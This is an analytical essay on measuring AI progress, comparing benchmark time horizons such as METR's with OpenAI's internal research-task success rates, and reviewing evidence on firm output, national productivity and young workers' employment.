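Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei's definition of the term includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers this unlikely, and the prediction can soon be checked. By contrast, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) includes the forecast that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held, which cannot be proven wrong before 2035.

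### What a surprise is evidence of

A surprise shows that the forecast was wrong, but the pace may not have changed, because the forecaster may have had the wrong pace from the start. Suppose someone expects the time horizon to double every seven months, but it doubles every four. After a year, the horizon is 2.4 times as long as they expected, and after two years it is 5.9 times as long. If they never correct their estimate, they will be more surprised each year even though the pace is constant.

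Progress can also fall short of a forecast without slowing down. *AI 2027* assumed that progress would speed up, and measured progress then fell short of its scenario. Over the same months, the frontier on Epoch AI's index was still advancing at the faster pace it had reached in 2024.

Both errors matter when interpreting the reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of the speed-up in the trends that followed at about 4%. Lifland moved his median forecast for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi argues that people who changed their minds this much were correcting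 an earlier mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The AI Futures Project names METR's report as its most important source, so the wave of revisions is also not independent confirmation that AI is speeding up. The project's calculation starts from METR's central figures, a pace of 2 with AI and 1.2 without it, which means AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues place that five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. With METR's lower figure of a 1.3-fold rise, the multiplier would be about 1.2. In February, uplift was the measure on which the scenario was furthest from reality. Part of that reversal may come from the group using METR's estimate instead of its own.

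Other evidence points to a smaller change. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI measured its own models on a scale similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied.

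## Compare test scores with real work

A benchmark task can differ a great deal from the same task in a company, even if the finished products look alike. One GDPval task is to write a quote for medical equipment. An account manager doing this at work might know that the price spreadsheet is out of date, or that a colleague promised the client a discount last year, and nobody would think to put either fact in the request. The client may not have decided what they want, and the finance department may have to approve the price. The manager may never learn why a client turned the quote down, and the company may not notice that the price is too low until it has signed the contract.

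Missing context and unclear goals make an agent fail more often. Slow feedback gives it fewer chances to correct itself, and a failure does more harm when nobody notices the error. In its list of differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes, METR also notes that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and that few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

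SWE-bench Verified counts a fix to a program as a success if it passes a set of automatic tests. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents. An agent that scores 80% on the tests would then produce acceptable work about 40% of the time. If its success rate fell as steeply with task length as Claude Mythos Preview's does, a drop from 80% to 40% would correspond to about three doublings of task length, so requiring maintainers' approval could make its time horizon about eight times shorter. The result applies to agents that get no feedback, whereas a maintainer would often explain what was wrong and ask for another attempt.

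### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI can study real work directly because its researchers give coding agents tasks all day. It first published success rates for these tasks on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The November update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, extends the figures to October. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

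These are estimates. For the September post, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could inflate the success rate. For example, if 70 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 46% of those succeeded, there would be about 32 successes. If the other 30 tasks all failed, the true success rate would be about 32%.

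The September figures also included successes with human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI had updated its method by then, so the two sets of figures should not be joined into one series.

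Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
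| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The bottom row of the table is surprising, since a program can test code and agents do well on coding benchmarks. Evidently, a task can be easy to test and still hard to complete. Monitoring may score well partly because many training runs go smoothly and the agent only has to report that nothing is wrong.

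This spread makes the rise since March harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest inference code, the agents would succeed on 38.5% of them. If half were monitoring, they would succeed on 52%, even if no agent had improved. By August, researchers were using agents for more of every kind of work, and OpenAI listed technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table, among the categories with notable increases. But OpenAI also saw researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks as the models got better, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the agents by giving its October agents a random sample of the tasks from March.

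In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone. The claim and the result can both be true, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

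### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses such data to argue that benchmark-based charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and it covers only one period.

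Naam estimates METR's 80% horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The estimate is almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. These horizons are extrapolated rather than measured, so an error in the rule of thumb would change the ratios.

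Some of the gap comes from whose working time each side counts. METR times newcomers to a project, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, they will be much shorter than METR's for the same task. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten but objects that the gaps are larger. Still, dividing them by ten would leave factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings, which is six or seven months of progress at METR's November rate.

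Faulty requests could explain more. If 15% of requests are too unclear for any agent to fulfil, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve like Mythos Preview's, the 94% horizon is about five times shorter than the 80% horizon, so the unclear requests would shorten the overall 80% horizon by that factor.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He says this doesn't change his overall conclusions. The adjustment helps show what the model could do under good conditions, but employers have less reason to make it because unclear requests and broken tools are part of the work. Naam mentions no such correction for Google, so the nine-minute and 16-minute figures may not be directly comparable.

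The gap also depends on the success rate. We can roughly estimate the 50% horizon from OpenAI's two October figures by placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range, and fitting the kind of curve METR uses. This gives about 2.2 hours. Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means 50% success, as METR's headline figures do, the benchmark estimate is 14 to 18 times as long as the one from real work. Differences in familiarity with the code could account for the whole gap, although nobody has shown that they do.

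Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of many hours does not mean an employee can hand over a day's work and rely on the result. His ratios are much weaker evidence about whether AI can do the same task in an office as in a test, because the test and office figures use different measures of length and cover different requests.

### The growth in the same data

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew so slowly from June to October. The success rates from March and October allow a partial check of this claim. The table is based on a separate curve fitted to each month's rates, as just described.

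| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grew in this calculation, as Naam argues. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and moved the 80% point back towards short tasks. But 13 and 16 minutes lie far outside the range of the tasks behind the calculation, and rounding alone makes them unreliable. With percentages that OpenAI would have rounded to the same whole numbers, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 in October, so it might have more than doubled or even fallen slightly. Naam used more detailed monthly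 data, so his result doesn't depend on the four rounded percentages, but it does depend on how OpenAI chose and classified short tasks.

If both months' curves had the average of their two slopes, the same success rates would imply a doubling every 3.5 months at every success level. That is close to METR's November estimate of 3.6 months and to the pace of OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. That index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, or one doubling about every 3.7 months at five points per doubling.

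Comparing the success rates directly requires fewer assumptions. Their log-odds rose by 1.8 a year on the two-to-four-hour tasks and 2.2 a year on the longer ones, compared with the 1.9 calculated earlier for METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved on work that takes several hours about as fast as models improve on METR's tests, unless much of the rise came from changes in what researchers delegated. If that pace continued, the agents would complete 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks by about August 2027.

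A gap of 33 to 41 times is just over five doublings. It would delay a given level of ability by about a year and a half at METR's November rate and by three years at the older seven-month rate. Naam similarly calculates that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. But if he is right about the 80% horizon, the delay keeps getting longer.

### Work that only people can judge

A task is verifiable if someone can check its result quickly and clearly, often with a program. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, because the check shows which attempts to strengthen. This is much harder when success has no clear definition or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Models may therefore improve faster on verifiable tasks than on other work.

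For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues included work that requires this kind of judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff do for a living, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR did see models improve at designing evaluations. It rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than the standard for a design METR would actually use. Two verbal ratings are also not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he was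 not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

These tasks come from one organisation, whose staff may be unusually demanding judges of evaluations. But they would use such a design themselves, so their judgement is closer to a real employer's than an automatic score is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested judgement over a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers from them. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this method to sending AI-written papers to peer reviewers,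 who are overworked and often inconsistent.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew their own answers and might undervalue a different approach. A conference paper can take months of work, far longer than any reliable time horizon, so the failure does not contradict METR's chart. But task length alone would not explain why the agents finished the engineering and still made almost no progress on the question.

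OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that they credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. These are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions better than a program's, but they suggest that models have started to contribute to ideas that used to come only from people.

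### When handing over a task saves time

Whether success rates like OpenAI's make delegation worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. The person spends c hours checking the agent's result, and does the whole task again if the agent has failed. With a success rate of p, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × 3

The table applies this to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks.

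| | Success rate | Half an hour of checking | One hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 2.81 hours, saves 6% | 3.31 hours, loses 10% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 2.12 hours, saves 29% | 2.62 hours, saves 13% |

Delegating a task breaks even at a success rate of 17% if checking the result takes half an hour, and at 33% if it takes an hour. If the success rate rose evenly in log-odds, it passed 33% around the end of June. A researcher who needs an hour to check a result would therefore have lost time by delegating in spring and gained time by autumn, even though the agents improved at a steady pace.

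OpenAI's figures on use are consistent with such a change. The agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold from May to October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each calendar day. The median researcher's use cost more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Success rates only doubled or nearly tripled between March and October. Crossing the threshold cannot be the only reason use grew, because researchers also learned to run many agents at once. Agents that run longer also do not necessarily finish more work. A surge in use is therefore poor evidence that the models are improving faster.

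Staff also say they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research division, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question about their team's computing, the median was 30%. The trade was hypothetical, and people who build a product may overvalue it, but the answers are easier to understand if researchers know which tasks to delegate. If checking an agent's work takes half an hour and researchers redo failed tasks by hand, a three-hour task takes 1.13 hours on average at the 79% success rate for monitoring and 2.75 hours at the 25% rate for inference code.

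The calculation is too pessimistic if part of a failed attempt is usable. If repairing a failure takes an hour and a half instead of three hours, the saving at 46% success rises from 29% to 56% with half an hour of checking. It is too optimistic if the check misses errors. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that people must spend considerable effort correcting. Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later costs 20 hours to put right. The expected time at 46% success is then

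0.5 + 0.54 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20) = 3.04 hours

and the saving has disappeared. People make costly mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the errors they would have made themselves. Someone new to the work may also miss more of the agent's errors than an expert would, and so gain less from the same agent.

The formula also leaves out the price of running the agent. At 46% success and half an hour of checking, delegation saves 53 minutes of a researcher's time, so it is worthwhile only if the run costs less than 53 minutes of that person's work. Each result still needs checking when several agents run at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at peak times, and checking four results at half an hour each takes two hours. People can start more work than they can properly review, which is one reason why more activity at OpenAI doesn't by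 itself show that its research is progressing faster.

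## Look for the gains in firms' output

If AI saves an employee an hour, the employer gains only when that hour produces something of value. Staff must have access to the AI and use it, the firm must turn the saved time into more or better finished work, and customers must want that work. Part of the gain can be lost at each step, and no single data source covers all the steps.

| Step | Where to look | What can mislead |
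|---|---|---|
| Access and use | Surveys of firms and workers | A firm that tried AI once counts the same as one that relies on it |
| Time saved | Randomised trials | The people and tasks in the trial may not be typical |
| More finished work | Records of what developers and companies produce | Small units, such as lines of code, can multiply without more products |
| Sales | Downloads, company accounts | Competition can pass the gain on to customers as lower prices |
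| National productivity | Government statistics | Everything else that happens in the economy |

### Trials that measure time saved

Randomised trials assign access to AI by chance, so differences in enthusiasm for it should not distort the comparison. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first such trials in 2023 (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. However, the tasks were self-contained and took about half an hour.

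METR got the opposite result in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had known for five years on average, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). People who know a program well have less to gain from AI's help and can still lose time checking it. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. Their mistake is a reason to distrust self-reports, including the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

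METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers now took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

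Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but saves none on the rest. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the trial covers 80 tasks and shows a saving of only 12.5%. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers are least willing to risk having to work without AI on the tasks where it helps most. A participant in the first trial describes the same habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the 19% slowdown may be somewhat overstated too.

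*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a 20% speedup using assumptions that deliberately favor a high figure. Developers also worked on other things while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken, a problem no correction can solve. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and a design in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.

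Trials in other professions mostly tested older tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) lists studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing. It notes that most of this literature finds gains of 15–50%, but that most estimates come from autocomplete and chatbots, and that the evidence on agents is limited and mixed. Even a reliable estimate from 2023 is weak evidence of how much an accountant would gain by handing an agent a whole set of files in late 2026.

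### A company that set out to double its output

Records from companies cover newer systems and more people, but those people choose when to use AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. He planned to measure this by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

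*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. On the company's own measure, the increase was 2.31-fold.

To estimate AI's part in this, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Changes common to the whole company would then account for another factor of 1.43. AI may have caused some of that too, because this method leaves out any gain that everyone shares. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet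 adopted AI, gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

He and colleagues found little sign that the public target led people to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when each developer adopted AI but changed little at the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer grew 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, but nobody knows how many of those fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced.

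The gain was about 44% in code repositories (each holding the code of one project) created since 2022. In older repositories it was 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The result for older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. The gain also grew over time. Output was about 1.5 times its original level after three months of AI use and twice its original level after nine.

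Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request went from under $2 to about $19. If the whole increase in output came from the extra spending, each additional pull request cost about $45. That is less than the cost of an hour of most engineers' time, but it excludes colleagues' review time. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending and encouraged staff to experiment.

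### From code to customers

A merged pull request is only part of a product. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, through the later stages of making one. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output after developers adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work on their own.

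| Unit of output | What it is | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The text of the program | 17.3 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for review | 2.5 |
| Repositories | Projects the developer worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers as its gain from AI. The 2.5 for pull requests is not far from the twofold increase at the company that He and colleagues studied, so that company's customers may have received much less than twice as much new software.

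Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, moderately on Google's and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a larger share now attract almost no users. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data are better evidence about consumer apps than about business software, because they leave out software that firms write for themselves or sell to other firms, where a small improvement can be valuable without any download.

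### Why the gains shrink

Writing code is one stage of a process in which people also decide what to build, review changes and prepare releases. If review and release preparation don't speed up too, the extra code waits in a queue. The size of this problem depends on how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

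For a single stage in which code and human effort count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 17.3 raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount of code adds practically nothing more. If effort doubles along with the code, output doubles too. With an elasticity of 1, which is what Cotra's square-root formula for research assumes, 17.3 times the code would more than quadruple output. The model in the paper links several stages with different weights, so the closeness of 26% to the 30% rise in releases is a coincidence.

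A firm can therefore gain more by speeding up the slowest stage than by producing more code. At the company with the twofold target, pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

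Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not collapse, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They also found that changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones, but it compares simple averages, and developers may give agents such as OpenAI's Codex easier work.

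Outside software, the slow stage might be a client's decision, a court date or a signature from someone who is legally responsible. A law firm that drafts contracts in a tenth of the time still has to wait for the other side to read them.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Small effects on the economy would be unsurprising if few firms used AI. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses about their AI use every two weeks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22% expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports 22% by July.

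Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, April 2026). A chart that joins the two series shows a jump that comes partly from the change in wording.

The share of firms also understates how many people work with AI, because most firms are small. Weighted by employment, the share rises from 18% to 32%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

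Hours of use are a better guide to possible effects on output. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November. Suppose they got 30% more done in those hours, which is the gain Goldman Sachs found for two specific uses of AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. The whole economy would then produce 1.7% more, or about 0.6% a year since the release of ChatGPT. If only a sixth of the gain reached finished output, as with the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, the effect would be 0.1% a year. The same calculation for late 2026 would give a larger number, because hours of use have probably grown since and agents can work unattended.

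Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Despite the wider use, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect test, because a firm whose competitors all have the same tool may have to pass the savings on to its customers.

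### National productivity

Labour productivity is the value of output per hour worked. In American businesses outside farming, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% from July to September 2026, according to the official estimate reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the government revises them. In early September, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and two months later it raised the estimate to 2.1%. Productivity also rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

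US productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. This improvement began three years before ChatGPT was released. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish newspaper report on the latest revisions, productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth therefore slowed while AI use rose. AI may still have helped, since growth could have slowed more without it.

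*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent improvement probably reflects factors older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. In a March analysis, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

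In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas writes that he at first saw no effect in the national data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. A revision can show that productivity grew faster than people thought, but showing that AI was the reason requires a further comparison. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, compares industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Its main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

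Spending on AI can also raise GDP without making its users more productive, because building a data centre is itself economic activity. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore separates growth due to AI investment from broader changes in productivity and the labour market, and reports limited signs of those changes. In Canada, the investment itself adds little to GDP. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP* cites a Royal Bank of Canada estimate that the country imports 75% of the equipment.

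### Delay or limited usefulness

There are two main explanations for such a small effect. One is the delay predicted in the GDPval paper while firms reorganise around a new technology. The economist Joël Blit told Global News that firms first insert it into their existing routines, which helps only slightly. Barnes & Noble, for example, used the internet to track stock, while Amazon rebuilt bookselling around it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise predicted little effect at first, because adoption was low and firms had yet to make complementary investments such as retraining staff and changing procedures.

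The other explanation is that AI is profitable for only a small part of all work. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a ten-year gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with a paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with more optimistic inputs. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual rate. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many tasks AI can do profitably. Both papers predate capable agents. AI's progress on whole pieces of work since then makes Acemoglu's 4.6% look low, though checking and repairing its output reduces what firms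 save on each task.

If delay is the main reason, firms that adopted AI early should keep pulling ahead of otherwise similar firms that adopted it late, especially if they have changed their procedures. Releases and sales should also start to catch up with the amount of code. If limited usefulness is the reason, the gains should level off soon after adoption, and firms that changed their procedures should do little better than the rest.

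The evidence so far partly supports both explanations, delay and limited usefulness. Developers at the company with the twofold target gained more the longer they used AI, and the company had to rebuild its review process to keep up, which supports delay. The weak results in older code support limited usefulness, because much of the software that businesses depend on is old. Profits have stayed flat while use has grown, which could support either explanation.

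Better models complicate the comparison. At METR's November rate, achievable task length grows almost sixfold in nine months, the time developers at that company needed to double their output. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of new models. A large employer could do so by giving all its teams the same model and randomly choosing which ones reorganise their work first. If the reorganised teams deliver much more finished work after a year, old procedures were holding the others back.

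## Look for effects on employment

Even if AI makes firms much more productive, employment can fall, rise or stay the same. The outcome depends on what happens to the tasks that remain, how much more customers buy, and whether firms adjust by dismissing people or by hiring fewer.

### How the same gain can cut jobs or create them

When AI takes over part of a job, the remaining part often becomes more valuable. If AI drafts a lawyer's contracts, for example, the lawyer's pay depends on how many other people can negotiate them. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in *Expertise* (2025) that automating a job's simple tasks can reduce the number of jobs but raise their pay, while automating its expert tasks can lower pay.

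Cheaper work also attracts more customers. Suppose 100 accountants prepare 10,000 tax returns a year at $300 each, and AI lets each of them prepare 50% more. If wages are the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $200. Economists describe the customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, sales grow by a factor of 1.5^ε, and the number of accountants changes by a factor of

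1.5^ε / 1.5 = 1.5^(ε − 1)

Wages are rarely the only cost, so the last column assumes that they make up half of the total and the price falls only to $250.

| Elasticity of demand | Accountants needed if wages are the whole cost | Accountants needed if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 73 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 122 | 88 |

The same productivity gain removes 18 jobs or adds 22, depending on how much demand rises when the price falls. When wages are half the cost, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 2.2. If firms keep the saving as profit, the price does not fall and they need only 67 accountants. Demand for tax returns probably has a low elasticity, since people don't file extra returns when the price falls. Demand for legal advice may have a higher one, because many people who need it cannot afford it.

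Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces two-thirds of them, headcount falls by 5% a year. People looking for a first job lose out, so their employment is a sensible place to look for early effects.

### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, to track full-time employees at a fixed set of firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The August update includes data up to June 2026.

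After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in the exposed occupations lost their jobs. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, and the researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

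Earlier versions of the study used a different method and reported declines of 13% and 16%. The gap in July 2025 was 15% when measured the same way as the 19%.

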